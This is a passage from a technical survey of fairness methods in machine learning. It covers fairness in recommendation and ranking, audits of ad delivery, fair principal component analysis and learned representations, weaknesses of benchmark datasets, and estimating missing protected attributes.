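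The experts would also have to decide whether the formula was justified. EU law permits a rule that disadvantages a protected group if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Knowing how often high-risk students had claimed the grant improperly would help the experts judge this. But DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 students, and it had used the risk categories to help choose whom to investigate, so those cases aren't a random sample.

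The method can also miss discrimination altogether. If we remove sex from the loan table, the program can split the applicants only by income. It would find that the bank refused 75% of lower-income applicants and 30% of higher-income ones. The unequal treatment was in the higher-income cluster, where the program could not tell the 20 women from the 80 men. An auditor who learned that 80% of the lower-income applicants were women might instead suspect that income was a proxy for sex.

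## Recommendation: fairness to users and to providers

Recommender systems choose what to show each user and in what order, so they mainly affect people by dividing up users' limited attention. When a job site ranks applicants for employers, the applicant in fiftieth place is still on the list, but few employers will scroll that far. Moving one applicant, film or rental home up the list moves another down.

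Recommendation differs from lending in other ways too. People's tastes vary, so the best list for one user may be wrong for another. Both the users and the people on the list can have a claim to fair treatment. Each list also affects which clicks and ratings the system later learns from.

### Whose fairness is at stake

Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, calls the people who receive recommendations consumers and those who supply the recommended items providers. If a bank recommends its own credit cards, only consumers can be treated unfairly, because every card comes from the same bank. On Kiva, where members fund small loans to entrepreneurs, the members are essentially donors, so fairness matters only for the borrowers. A rental site has to consider both sides. Minority tenants should see homes similar to those that white tenants see, and minority landlords should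 get well-qualified tenants at the same rate as white landlords.

Providers have to wait for a suitable user to come along. Adding variety to every list doesn't solve this, because a site could show everyone the same minority-owned business and neglect the others. Burke suggests giving providers an artificial currency to bid for places in the lists, and dividing it equally between the protected group and everyone else. With 10 protected providers, 90 others and 1,800 credits, each protected provider would get 90 credits and each of the others 10, a ninefold difference that a site might find hard to justify.

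The survey *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) reports that most research considers either users or providers, but not both. As a result, notions of fairness for the two groups have developed separately.

### Fairness to users

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendation Independence*, require recommendations to be statistically independent of a chosen attribute, such as a job applicant's sex. This is statistical parity applied to recommendations. Their earlier methods matched only the average prediction across groups. The 2018 methods also match the variance, or spread, of the predictions.

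Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, object that tastes really do differ between groups. In the film ratings they studied, women gave musicals an average of 3.79 out of 5 and men 3.58, so identical predictions would be wrong for at least one group. They compare the groups' prediction errors instead. Their main measure, value unfairness, is the average over all items of

|(predicted − true rating, women) − (predicted − true rating, men)|,

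where each rating is the group's average for that item.

Suppose women would rate a course 4 on average and men 3, and the system predicts 3.5 for both. The average predictions are equal, as independence requires, but the system will recommend the course too rarely to women and too often to men. Value unfairness is |−0.5 − 0.5| = 1. A second measure, absolute unfairness, ignores the direction of the errors, so it is zero here. Of the other two measures, one counts only underestimates, which matter if a student could miss a good course, and the other counts only overestimates, which waste users' time.

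Yao and Huang tested penalties for these measures on matrix factorization, a standard method that describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers and combines them to predict ratings. They simulated 400 students and 300 courses, with ratings of −1 or 1. Most of the men but few of the women liked science courses, and the groups also differed in which courses they tended to rate. Penalizing value unfairness reduced it from 0.65 to 0.25 and cut the squared error from 0.32 to 0.13. Penalizing the difference in average predictions reduced that difference but raised value unfairness to 0.70.

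Fairness improved accuracy here because the test compared predictions with the students' true preferences, which the lopsided training data misrepresented. The effect was much smaller on real ratings of 1,006 films by 2,953 people, where the penalty reduced value unfairness from 0.234 to 0.223 and left the error almost unchanged. Part of the remaining unfairness may be noise, because the measure uses the absolute size of each film's gap, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out.

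Equal prediction errors across groups seem the better aim for films, where the user's taste should decide what is recommended. Jobs are different because, as Burke points out, men may click more optimistically on high-paying jobs. A system that predicted everyone's clicks perfectly would then show men better-paid jobs than equally qualified women. A job site that wants to prevent this has to control the salaries it recommends to each group, even if their clicks differ.

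### Exposure in proportion to merit

For providers, Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, start from the attention that each position receives. Suppose a site ranks four applicants by relevance, the share of employers who would find each one suitable. A common assumption is that attention falls with rank as 1 / log₂(rank + 1):

| Rank | Group | Relevance | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
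| 1 | A | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 3 | B | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Sorting by relevance is the best order for employers, but it gives group B much less opportunity because of a small difference in merit. Group B's average relevance is 2.5% lower than group A's (0.785 against 0.805), while its average attention, or exposure, is 43% lower (0.47 against 0.82).

Singh and Joachims' remedy is to make each group's exposure proportional to its average relevance:

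Exposure(A) / Relevance(A) = Exposure(B) / Relevance(B).

No single order of these four applicants achieves this, so the method mixes several orders. Let P_ij be the probability that applicant i appears at rank j, u_i the applicant's relevance and v_j the attention at that rank. A program finds the probabilities that maximize

Σ u_i · P_ij · v_j,

subject to the fairness condition and the requirement that every applicant has one place and every place one applicant. Both the total and the conditions are linear, so standard software solves the problem quickly. The program then converts the probabilities into a set of complete rankings and picks one at random for each user.

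For the four applicants, one solution is to show the order A, B, A, B to 54% of employers and B, A, B, A to the other 46%, always placing the more relevant member of each group first. Group B's exposure is then 2.5% lower than group A's, the same as the gap in relevance. The total above, which measures the list's usefulness to employers, falls by only 0.3%.

Singh and Joachims also offer a parity version, in which both groups get equal exposure whatever their relevance. In their test with six similar applicants, this lowered the usefulness score by 0.4%, from 3.8193 to 3.8031. The loss depends on how close the groups are in relevance. If group B's relevances were 0.03 and 0.02, equal exposure would reduce usefulness by 20% in the four-person example. Exposure proportional to relevance would be impossible there, because even the last two places receive 57% as much attention as the first two,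 far more than the two nearly irrelevant applicants would merit.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many users. If only one employer searches, only one ranking appears, and one group does better in it. Within each group, the more relevant applicant still gets much more attention than one who is almost as relevant. Singh and Joachims can treat each person as a separate group, but Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found individual fairness largely unexplored in information retrieval (the study of search and ranking). The attention figures may also be wrong. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that items that stand out visually draw more attention than their position suggests.

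### Re-ranking candidates at LinkedIn

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe a simpler method that LinkedIn uses in its search tool for recruiters. It reorders the list after a model has scored the candidates, so it is a form of post-processing:

1. Set a target share p for each group. LinkedIn uses the group's share of all candidates who match the recruiter's search.
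2. For each place k on the list, calculate how many members of each group the top k should contain. The minimum is p · k rounded down, and the maximum is p · k rounded up.
3. If any group is below its minimum, fill the place with the highest-scoring remaining candidate from such a group.
4. Otherwise, choose the highest-scoring candidate from the groups that are still below their maximum.

If 40% of the matching candidates are women, the top five must include at least two women and the top ten at least four. In the four-person example, with a target of half from each group, the first place goes to A because A has the highest score. The second must go to B, the third goes to A again on score, and the fourth must go to B. Compared with the other methods, the results are:

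| Method | Order | Exposure of B compared with A | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | A, A, B, B | 43% lower | None |
| LinkedIn's method | A, B, A, B | 29% lower | 0.06% |
| Exposure in proportion to relevance | Mixture of two orders | 2.5% lower | 0.26% |
| Equal exposure | Even mixture of the same orders | Equal | 0.28% |

LinkedIn's method balances the number of people from each group but not their exposure, because the group with slightly higher scores keeps getting the higher position in each pair. But it needs no estimate of attention and no randomization.

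With four or more groups, the method can miss some of the minimums, because several groups may need the same place. Geyik and colleagues prove that another version always meets them all. It adds a candidate from a group each time that group's minimum rises, then moves high scorers up as far as the other minimums allow. LinkedIn chose the first, simpler version for gender.

In 2018, LinkedIn ran a three-week experiment with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom got the reordered lists. The share of searches that met every minimum rose from 33% to 95%. The less well represented gender's share of the top 100 was typically about 23% below its target in the ordinary lists and about 1% below in the new ones. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted did not change significantly, and LinkedIn introduced the method for all recruiters.

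The experiment is good evidence that the reordering did recruiters little harm. It is weaker evidence that women benefited, because Geyik and colleagues report only total messages, not how many went to women. The target is also based only on candidates who match the recruiter's search, so a requirement of ten years' unbroken employment may exclude many qualified women before the method calculates their share.

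*Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, finds that changing the model itself (in-processing) usually loses less accuracy than adjusting its output (post-processing). *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking* (2019) added a training penalty based on comparisons between pairs of items, which significantly improved fairness in a large commercial recommender. But LinkedIn applies other rules after scoring, such as removing people who work at the recruiter's own company, and these could undo any balance the model achieved.

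A language model that ranks job applicants is also a recommender. In many of the tests described earlier, such models made a separate decision or salary estimate for each applicant, and the gaps were a few points or percent. In a ranking, a consistent preference of that size could matter much more, since differences of 0.01 decided every place in the example. LinkedIn's method would work on a language model's list too, because it needs only the order of the candidates and their groups.

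### Auditing who sees an advertisement

Discrimination in recommendations is hard to notice. A woman who is refused a loan knows about the refusal, but *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that women may never learn of a job advertisement shown only to men. Auditors therefore have to generate their own evidence.

One way to test for unfairness to users is to simulate them. In a 2015 study, Datta and colleagues created artificial male and female users and recorded the ads that Google showed them. The male users more often saw ads for a coaching service that promised high salaries. The researchers could not tell whether Google, the advertisers, the websites or other users had caused the difference.

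Auditors can rule out the advertiser's choices as the cause of skewed delivery by buying the ads themselves. The human rights group Global Witness ran real job ads from Indeed on Facebook, with gender-neutral pictures and wording. Facebook still showed them selectively by gender, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later found that its owner, Meta, had discriminated, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026).

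The way Meta sells ads makes such a result unsurprising. For each user, it holds an auction in which every ad has a score:

advertiser's bid × estimated chance of a click or other action + quality of the ad.

If the system predicts that men are more likely to click on an ad for a truck-driving job, the ad will win more auctions to be shown to men, even if the advertiser wants to reach everyone.

Meta now corrects for this in housing ads under a 2022 legal settlement, and has voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit ads. The system compares each group's share of an ad's showings with its share of all ads shown to the advertiser's target audience, then adjusts the bids to bring the two closer. If men should get 50% of the showings but get 40%, the skew is 10%, because 10% of the showings would have to move to men.

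Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the correction from outside Meta in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran two copies of each ad and labeled one as a housing ad, which switches the correction on. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each copy had a budget of $20 for one day and an audience of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. They tested each of the six ads three times for race and three times for gender, which gave 36 pairs.

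Without the correction, the racial skew was above 10% in all 18 tests. With it, the skew was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender skew was already below 5% in most cases. These figures somewhat overstate how well the correction worked. Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's targets, so they estimated them from the average results of the corrected ads, and those ads were bound to come fairly close to their own average. But the change is also clear without the estimate, since Black users received 60–65% of the showings of the hair-product ad without the correction and 43–44% with it.

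When Imana and colleagues labeled the same ad as a job or credit ad, black users received 55–60% of its showings. The voluntary version of the correction thus had much less effect, although this comparison covers only one ad.

The correction also made ads less useful. On average, they reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of the six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. Philosophers call this leveling down, meaning that the gap closes because the better-off group loses and nobody gains. When Imana and colleagues instead divided an ad's budget between groups, the ad reached more people in every group than it did with Meta's method, at a lower cost. Fairness therefore did not require the loss, which came from how Meta built the correction.

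Meta's measure can also miss unfairness because it counts how many times an ad is shown rather than how many people see it. If Meta showed an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the ad would score as perfectly balanced.

### Feedback loops

Most of the methods above assume that relevance is known, but recommenders usually estimate it from clicks, and people can click only on what they see. Suppose the site in the four-person example measures an applicant's relevance by clicks per showing. Few employers look at the lower places, so the expected click rates are 0.81, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.34. Group B now appears 44% less relevant than group A, although the true difference is 2.5%. The site will keep the same order, and the new clicks will seem to confirm its estimate.

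The loop can also make an unfair ranking satisfy the fairness criterion. Group B's exposure is 43% lower than group A's in the original ranking, and its measured relevance is 44% lower, so an auditor who used the site's own relevance scores would find exposure almost perfectly proportional to merit.

Yao and Huang describe a similar loop in education. If advisers or algorithms rarely recommend science courses to women, few women will rate such courses, and the system can't learn which women would enjoy them. Their simulation models the result of such a loop, not how it develops. Predictions were less fair when some groups were more likely than others to rate certain courses, less fair still when the groups who liked and disliked science were unequal in size, and least fair when both were true. All the simulated ratings were honest, so more truthful ratings would not have helped.

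Latanya Sweeney's study of arrest-record ads, mentioned earlier, offers evidence from a real system. According to Kamishima's 2023 slides, the advertiser explained the racial gap Sweeney found by saying that it chose the wording by last name alone. It first showed different texts at random, then favored whichever drew more clicks for each name. If that account is accurate, users' prejudices entered the system through their clicks, and the system showed the suggestive text to many more people.

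A site can correct for position by dividing each click rate by the attention that the position receives. In the example, 0.395 / 0.5 recovers the third applicant's relevance of 0.79. The site can estimate attention by occasionally moving items and seeing how their clicks change. Mixing several orders, as Singh and Joachims do, also helps, because it gives lower-ranked applicants some time near the top. But no correction can recover the relevance of someone whom the site never shows. Correcting for position also would not have fixed the arrest-record ads, where the bias lay in which ads users chose to click after seeing them.

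## Dimension reduction: fairness when data are compressed

A bank may hold hundreds of attributes about each applicant, and a photograph contains thousands of pixels. Analysts often compress such data before they sort people into clusters, train a model or draw a graph. This step, called dimension reduction, replaces many attributes with a few numbers that preserve most of the differences between people.

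The standard method is principal component analysis (PCA). Suppose a bank records applicants' incomes and savings on comparable scales, and people with higher incomes tend to have more savings. On a graph, the applicants form a long, narrow cloud. PCA finds the line that runs along the length of the cloud and replaces each applicant's income and savings with one number, their position on that line. It discards their distance from the line, which is usually small. With more attributes, PCA can keep several directions, all at right angles to each other.

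Let x be a person's attributes after subtracting the averages, and let the d columns of the matrix U be the directions to keep. PCA chooses U to minimize

Σ ‖x − UUᵀx‖²,

where the sum covers everyone in the data. UUᵀx is the best reconstruction of the person's attributes from the d numbers that remain, so the sum is the total reconstruction error. Minimizing this error is the same as keeping as much of the variation as possible.

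### How compression can favor one group

PCA minimizes the total error, so it may drop a direction that matters only to a small group. Suppose 90 people differ from each other only along one axis, and 10 people differ only along a second axis at right angles to the first. Each group has a mean of zero and a variance of 1. If an analyst keeps only one direction, these are some of the options:

| Direction kept | Variation lost, group of 90 | Variation lost, group of 10 | Total error |
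|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | 0% | 100% | 10 |
| Diagonal | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Second axis | 100% | 0% | 90 |

PCA keeps only the first axis, so all ten members of the small group look identical. If the second axis showed which of them would repay a loan, the compression would introduce unfairness before anyone had chosen a model or made a decision, because no model trained on the compressed data could tell the good borrowers from the bad ones.

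Counting both groups equally doesn't solve the problem. Every direction then has the same total error, so a tiny chance difference between the groups decides which axis PCA keeps. *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness* (Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues, 2019) shows that in such cases PCA can switch which group it favors when given a new sample from the same population.

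A milder version of this occurs in real data. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, compressed photographs of faces from 1,764 pixels to 20 numbers or fewer. The average reconstruction error was higher for women than for men, by up to 10% of the total error. The gap remained when they sampled men and women equally.

Researchers use the name "fair PCA" for two kinds of methods. One aims to preserve each group's data about equally well. The other aims to hide which group each person belongs to.

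### Equal loss for each group

Some groups are harder to compress than others, so Samadi and colleagues don't compare raw errors. They define a group's loss as its average error minus the lowest average error it could have if the analyst chose the d directions for that group alone. Their fair PCA solves

min over U of max {loss(A, U), loss(B, U)},

where A and B are the two groups. In the example, each group could have an error of zero on its own axis, so its loss equals its error. The solution is the diagonal, which raises the total error from 10 to 50.

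A second example shows why the raw error can mislead. Suppose group A varies equally in every direction on a plane and group B varies only horizontally, with a variance of 1 in each of these directions. Keeping any single direction leaves group A with an error of 1, so all directions tie when a program minimizes the larger error. The program might pick the vertical direction, which erases group B's variation without helping group A. Group A's loss is always zero, so minimizing the larger loss selects the horizontal direction.

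With two groups, the best solution always gives both the same loss. *Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization* (Shen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. If women's loss were larger than men's at the best solution, no small rotation of the directions could reduce women's loss, because reducing it would give a better solution. But some small rotation can always reduce a group's loss unless that loss is already zero. Women's loss would therefore be zero and men's loss would be negative, which is impossible. The result doesn't extend to three or more groups.

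Finding the solution is harder than ordinary PCA. Samadi and colleagues first solve an easier problem in which the program may keep a direction partially, then turn nearly all the partial directions into full ones. For two groups, their algorithm achieves the best possible loss for d directions but may need d + 1 directions to do it. Tantipongpipat and colleagues showed that two groups never need the extra direction, and that k groups need at most

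⌊√(2k + ¼) − 3/2⌋

extra ones, which is one for three groups and two for six. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard when the number of groups can grow, even if the analyst keeps only one direction.

These guarantees require solving the easier problem accurately. In tests on credit and census data with four to six groups, Tantipongpipat and colleagues almost always got exactly the number of directions they asked for. But in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) ran the faster, approximate code that Samadi and colleagues had published, which sometimes kept many more directions than requested. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem for two groups by computing the directions directly. Their algorithm was up to eight times as fast as the earlier one and took at most 86% longer than ordinary PCA.

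An analyst may also compress each record to eight numbers and later use only the first two, for example to draw a graph. A solution that is fair with all eight directions may be unfair when only the first two are used. *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025) therefore adds directions one by one. On data about defendants with COMPAS scores, its method kept the two groups' losses equal at each step up to the seventh direction.

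### The cost of protecting the worst-off group

In the example with 90 and 10 people, projecting onto the diagonal discards half the variation among the 90 so that the 10 can keep half of theirs. Many analysts would reject that trade. Keeping both axes avoids it and loses nothing, so it makes sense to check whether the analysis can use one more direction before accepting a large loss for the majority.

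Compromises are also possible. Kamani, Haddadpour and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Fair Principal Component Analysis*, look for solutions where nobody could reduce the total error without making the result less fair. Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, minimize

average error + λ · (largest loss of any group),

where the analyst chooses λ. They prove that, under certain conditions, a small λ reduces the largest loss much more than it raises the average error.

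This happens if we change the example so that the ten people vary along a line at 45 degrees to the first axis. Ordinary PCA then keeps a direction about 3 degrees from that axis, and the ten lose 44% of their variation. Turning the direction further toward their line reduces this loss, but each additional degree adds more to the total error than the last. At 5 degrees, their loss is 41% and the total error is only 2% higher than with ordinary PCA. At 10 degrees, their loss is 33%, but the total error is 27% higher.

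The original example doesn't meet the conditions. With the two lines at right angles, a penalty below λ = 0.8 changes nothing, and any penalty above 0.8 moves the solution all the way to the diagonal. Xu and colleagues also describe cases in which a small penalty has no effect, so an analyst should try several values of λ before judging how much the fairness penalty degrades the result.

### Auditing a compression

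An auditor can use the same calculation to look for discrimination. The auditor reconstructs everyone's data from the compressed version, averages the errors by group, and subtracts from each average the lowest error that group could have had. This requires the original data and each person's group, but no decisions, true outcomes or finished model, so it can reveal a problem before a bank has refused anyone.

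The choice between error and loss matters here too. Tantipongpipat and colleagues found that in the face data, the errors for men and women differed by about 10%, but women's loss was five to ten times men's. They conclude that auditors should compare losses. I would report both, because a large ratio can come from two small losses, and equal losses can leave one group with much blurrier pictures if its faces are harder to compress.

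Neither figure shows that anyone received a worse decision. A high loss for women in loan data would matter to applicants only if the discarded information helped to predict repayment. An auditor could check this by training the same model on the original and the compressed data and comparing its errors for women.

### Hiding group membership

Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis*, call a compression fair if nobody can infer a person's group from the compressed data. They test this with classifiers that predict the group. If a classifier labels 70% of women and 30% of men as women, for example, the gap between the groups is 40 percentage points. Let Δ be the largest gap that any classifier of a given type can achieve.

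Any loan model of the same type that uses only the compressed data will then have approval rates for men and women that differ by at most Δ. This is because a rule that approves far more men than women would also predict an applicant's sex well. The guarantee is stronger than clean labels can give, because it covers any outcome a developer later decides to predict, but it applies only to models of the type tested.

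To reduce Δ, Olfat and Aswani keep as much variation as possible while limiting how much the groups' means and spreads differ in the compressed data. If both groups follow normal distributions, matching their means and spreads makes the groups indistinguishable.

The example with 90 and 10 people shows why equal means are not enough to hide group membership. Both groups have a mean of zero in every direction. But on the first axis, all ten members of the small group are at zero and the other 90 people are spread out, so anyone who isn't at zero must belong to the large group. On the diagonal, the two groups have equal spread, and if their distributions also have the same shape, nobody can infer membership from the compressed data. The two kinds of fair PCA give the same result in this case.

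Sometimes no direction hides which group people belong to. Kleindessner and colleagues give an example in which one group sits at a single point and another is evenly spaced on a circle around it. Whichever direction the analyst keeps, the first group stays at one point and almost everyone in the second lies to one side or the other.

Olfat and Aswani tested their method on 15 datasets, keeping five directions each time. These are the results for two of them, measured on records they had set aside. The last two columns give the largest gap that each type of classifier achieved when guessing the group:

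| Data | Constraint | Variation kept | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census | None | 11% | 54 points | 54 points |
| US census | Means | 9% | 14 points | 35 points |
| US census | Means and spreads | 5% | 7 points | 15 points |
| Reoffending | None | 56% | 24 points | 26 points |
| Reoffending | Means | 47% | 8 points | 16 points |
| Reoffending | Means and spreads | 39% | 8 points | 21 points |

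Limiting the difference in means hid much of the information from linear classifiers, which add up weighted attributes, but less of it from nonlinear ones. On the reoffending data, the second constraint discarded more variation without improving the result.

The method also helped with clustering. Olfat and Aswani sorted about 6,000 women into three clusters by their daily physical activity, as a health insurer might. After ordinary PCA, the share of women over 40 ranged from 9% to 43% across the clusters. With both constraints, it ranged only from 36% to 37%.

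### A faster method and its limits

Kleindessner and colleagues found a much simpler way to equalize the means. They remove the direction in which the two groups' means differ, then run ordinary PCA on what is left. This minimizes the usual error subject to Uᵀ(mean of A − mean of B) = 0. No linear function of the compressed data is then correlated with group membership. Their program took less than half a second with 800 attributes, whereas Olfat and Aswani's took more than 2,000 seconds with 100.

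They also applied it to 202,599 photographs of celebrities. To hide whether people wore glasses, the program gave every face something that looked like glasses. It failed to hide whether they wore hats or were bald, perhaps because hats and hair vary so much.

In another test, they compressed 2,261 US census records to ten numbers and trained three kinds of classifier to predict high income. The table gives the gap between men's and women's rates of favorable predictions, in percentage points:

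| Compression | Linear classifier | Kernel classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| Equal loss for each group | 13 | 18 | 18 |
| Equal means | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Equal means and similar spreads | 0 | 9 | 7 |

Samadi and colleagues' method, in the second row, unsurprisingly did little to reduce the gap, since it doesn't try to hide anyone's sex. Equalizing the means worked well for the linear classifier, whose accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.3%, but it hardly helped with the two nonlinear ones. The zero in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because that classifier's accuracy was 75.1%, exactly what it would get by predicting a low income for everyone.

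The nonlinear classifiers may also have memorized the records. On the German credit data, the kernel classifier matched 99.9% of the outcomes after both ordinary PCA and the equal-means version, and its gap by age was 12 points both times, as expected of a model that reproduces nearly every recorded outcome. These results are good evidence that equal means don't guarantee fair predictions, but the method may work better than they suggest with a classifier that hasn't memorized its data.

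### Learned representations

Neural networks can compress data more flexibly than PCA, which can keep only straight directions. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used them for fair representation learning, a form of pre-processing that tries to hide the protected attribute while keeping other information. Many methods train two networks against each other. One compresses the data, and the other is trained to predict each person's group from the compressed data. The first learns to make those predictions inaccurate.

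The two aims conflict whenever the protected attribute is related to the outcome. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) notes that a representation generally can't both hide the attribute completely and keep everything that helps to predict the outcome. In the loan table, where income is a proxy for sex, a compressed version would have to discard income to hide sex completely. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proves for image analysis that, if new cases resemble the training data, removing protected information that ordinary training would have used makes predictions worse.

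In practice, compressed data often still contain information about the hidden attribute. Researchers check for this by training a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the compressed data. *FairSplit* (2026) divides compressed data into a part meant to reveal the attribute and a "fair" part for making predictions. With features from CLIP, an existing image model, linear probes predicted the attribute from the fair part with 50% to 64% accuracy, where 50% is chance. But nonlinear probes recovered it in every setting tested.

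*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also found that a later classifier could recover attributes that adversarial training was supposed to suppress. It suggests that the network that predicts the attribute during training may be too weak, or that the attribute may be correlated with what the model has to predict. A stronger network could help with the first problem but not the second. A developer who shares compressed data should therefore test it with several kinds of classifier, including ones more powerful than the network used in training. Even if they all fail to recover the attribute, another classifier might succeed.

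## The main gaps: test data, missing protected attributes and legal proof

Researchers have at least one method for each combination of the two aims and the five tasks, but some methods are much better developed than others:

| Task | Discovery | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Searching records for discriminatory rules | Limits on unfairness during training, or separate cutoffs for each group |
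| Regression | Splitting a pay gap into explained and unexplained parts | Matching the groups' distributions of predictions |
| Clustering | Comparing the groups' average distances to their cluster centers | Building balanced clusters from fairlets |
| Recommendation | Running paired ads to see who receives them | Reordering lists to meet minimum shares |
| Dimension reduction | Comparing how much information each group loses | Fair PCA |

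Work on discovering discrimination is weakest in clustering and dimension reduction, where researchers have mostly measured unfairness on benchmark data rather than in customer segments or compressed files that companies use. The audit of Dutch student grants used clustering to examine risk labels, so it belongs under classification. Work on discovering discrimination in regression is older than fairness-aware data mining, but most of it concerns wages.

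The available counts show the same imbalance. Fabris and colleagues surveyed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to June 2021 and found that fair classification was the most common task "by far". *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 datasets that at least three fairness papers had used, 13 of which have a yes-or-no outcome. Both surveys concentrate on computer science, so they miss most of the economic research on pay.

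Legal cases cover a slightly wider range of tasks. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) covers 15 US lawsuits, complaints and regulatory actions. Of the 13 in its main list, three concern who sees an advertisement and one concerns insurance prices. Most of the others concern screening decisions or risk scores, and none concerns clustering or dimension reduction.

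### Old and flawed test data

Of the 558 articles, 118 used the Adult dataset, 81 used the COMPAS data on defendants and 35 used the German credit data. More than 100 other datasets appeared only once. The German data doesn't reliably record sex, and the two more popular datasets also have problems.

The Adult dataset contains answers to a March 1994 US Census Bureau survey, and many of the "US census" results in earlier sections come from it. The usual task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Fabris and colleagues see little social use in this prediction, and point out that a model's accuracy and fairness both depend heavily on the arbitrary $50,000 threshold. About 7% of the records have missing values, people tend to underreport their income in such surveys, and capital gains are capped at $99,999. The dataset's racial categories are also out of date.

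The COMPAS data come from ProPublica, a news organization that investigated racial bias in the score. Its journalists matched court, jail and prison records from Broward County, Florida, by name and date of birth, which introduced some errors. According to the company that developed the score, the file lacks several factors that COMPAS considers. The file also needs more cleaning than ProPublica did, and researchers who clean it differently can't easily compare their results.

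More seriously, the file records new arrests, not new crimes. Suppose 40 of 100 defendants in each of two groups commit another crime, but the police arrest 30 of the 40 in one group and only 20 of the 40 in the other. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will satisfy equalized odds on these data, but it will label 75% of the reoffenders in the first group as high-risk and only 50% in the second. A model that predicted the crimes perfectly would violate equalized odds, because its false positive rates, measured against arrests, would be 10 / 70 = 14% and 20 / 80 = 25%.

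Researchers have had alternatives to the Adult and COMPAS datasets since 2021. Ding and colleagues published newer census data to replace Adult. Bao and colleagues advised against using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods and recommended well-designed simulations instead. Fabris and colleagues described more than 200 other datasets, sorted by subject and task.

By 2026, researchers seem to have only partly moved away from old benchmark datasets. The count of 558 articles ends in June 2021. More recently, Bo and colleagues used council data from Bristol and the KAISEN audit used patient records, but the 2025 method that adds fair PCA directions one at a time still used the COMPAS data. Alessandro Fabris, who led the survey, also chose Adult and COMPAS for another study, which described them as the two most popular datasets in the field. Old benchmarks let researchers compare a new method with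 earlier ones, but a good result on them is weak evidence of how the method would treat a bank's current applicants. None of the 15 datasets that Le Quy and colleagues describe contains data collected after 2014.

### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

A bank that wants to check its loan decisions for racial bias may not know any applicant's race. US credit law forbids most lenders to consider race, so they generally don't collect it. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) adds that privacy rules encourage companies to hold as little personal data as possible, and that companies fear bad publicity from asking for such details.

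Missing data on protected attributes can obstruct a case even after the parties settle. When the insurer Allstate settled a lawsuit over racially unequal premiums in 2007, it had no record of its customers' race, so nobody could notify the people the settlement might cover. Mortgages are an exception because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to report data on applicants, including their race. Borrowers who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023 could therefore cite research that used public records to study racial disparities.

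Investigators often infer race from other information. The usual US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname and address with census data:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) · P(place | race).

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are black and half are white. If 3 in 10,000 black Americans and 1 in 10,000 white Americans live in a certain neighborhood, a resident with that surname has a 75% chance of being black. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Under its 2022 settlement over housing ads, Meta uses a version of BISG to estimate the race of the people who see each ad.

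An analyst can use such probabilities to assign each person to the likeliest group, or can count each person partly in every group. The loan table shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the table had no column for sex, and the analyst knew only that men were 80% of higher-income applicants and 20% of lower-income ones. The gaps in approval rates between men and women would be:

| Decisions | True gap | Likeliest sex assigned | Each person counted partly as both |
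|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own | 35 points | 45 points | 27 points |
| A model that approves only higher incomes | 60 points | 100 points | 60 points |

Assigning the most likely sex treats every higher-income applicant as a man, so it exaggerates the gap in both rows. Counting each higher-income applicant as 0.8 of a man and 0.2 of a woman gives the correct gap for the model, whose decisions depend only on income. But it misses 8 of the 35 points in the bank's own decisions, because the bank treated higher-income men and women differently. Nobody could detect that difference from income alone, so an auditor who relies on proxies can miss direct discrimination entirely.

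### Estimating groups without classifying people

The analyst only needs to know how many of the approved and refused applicants are women, not which ones. Fabris and colleagues use methods from quantification, the study of how to estimate the size of groups directly.

One simple method corrects for a program's known errors. Suppose that, in a sample of people who have stated their sex, a program labels 80% of the women and 20% of the men as women. It then labels 380 of 1,000 approved applicants as women. If *p* is the true share of women among them,

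0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.38,

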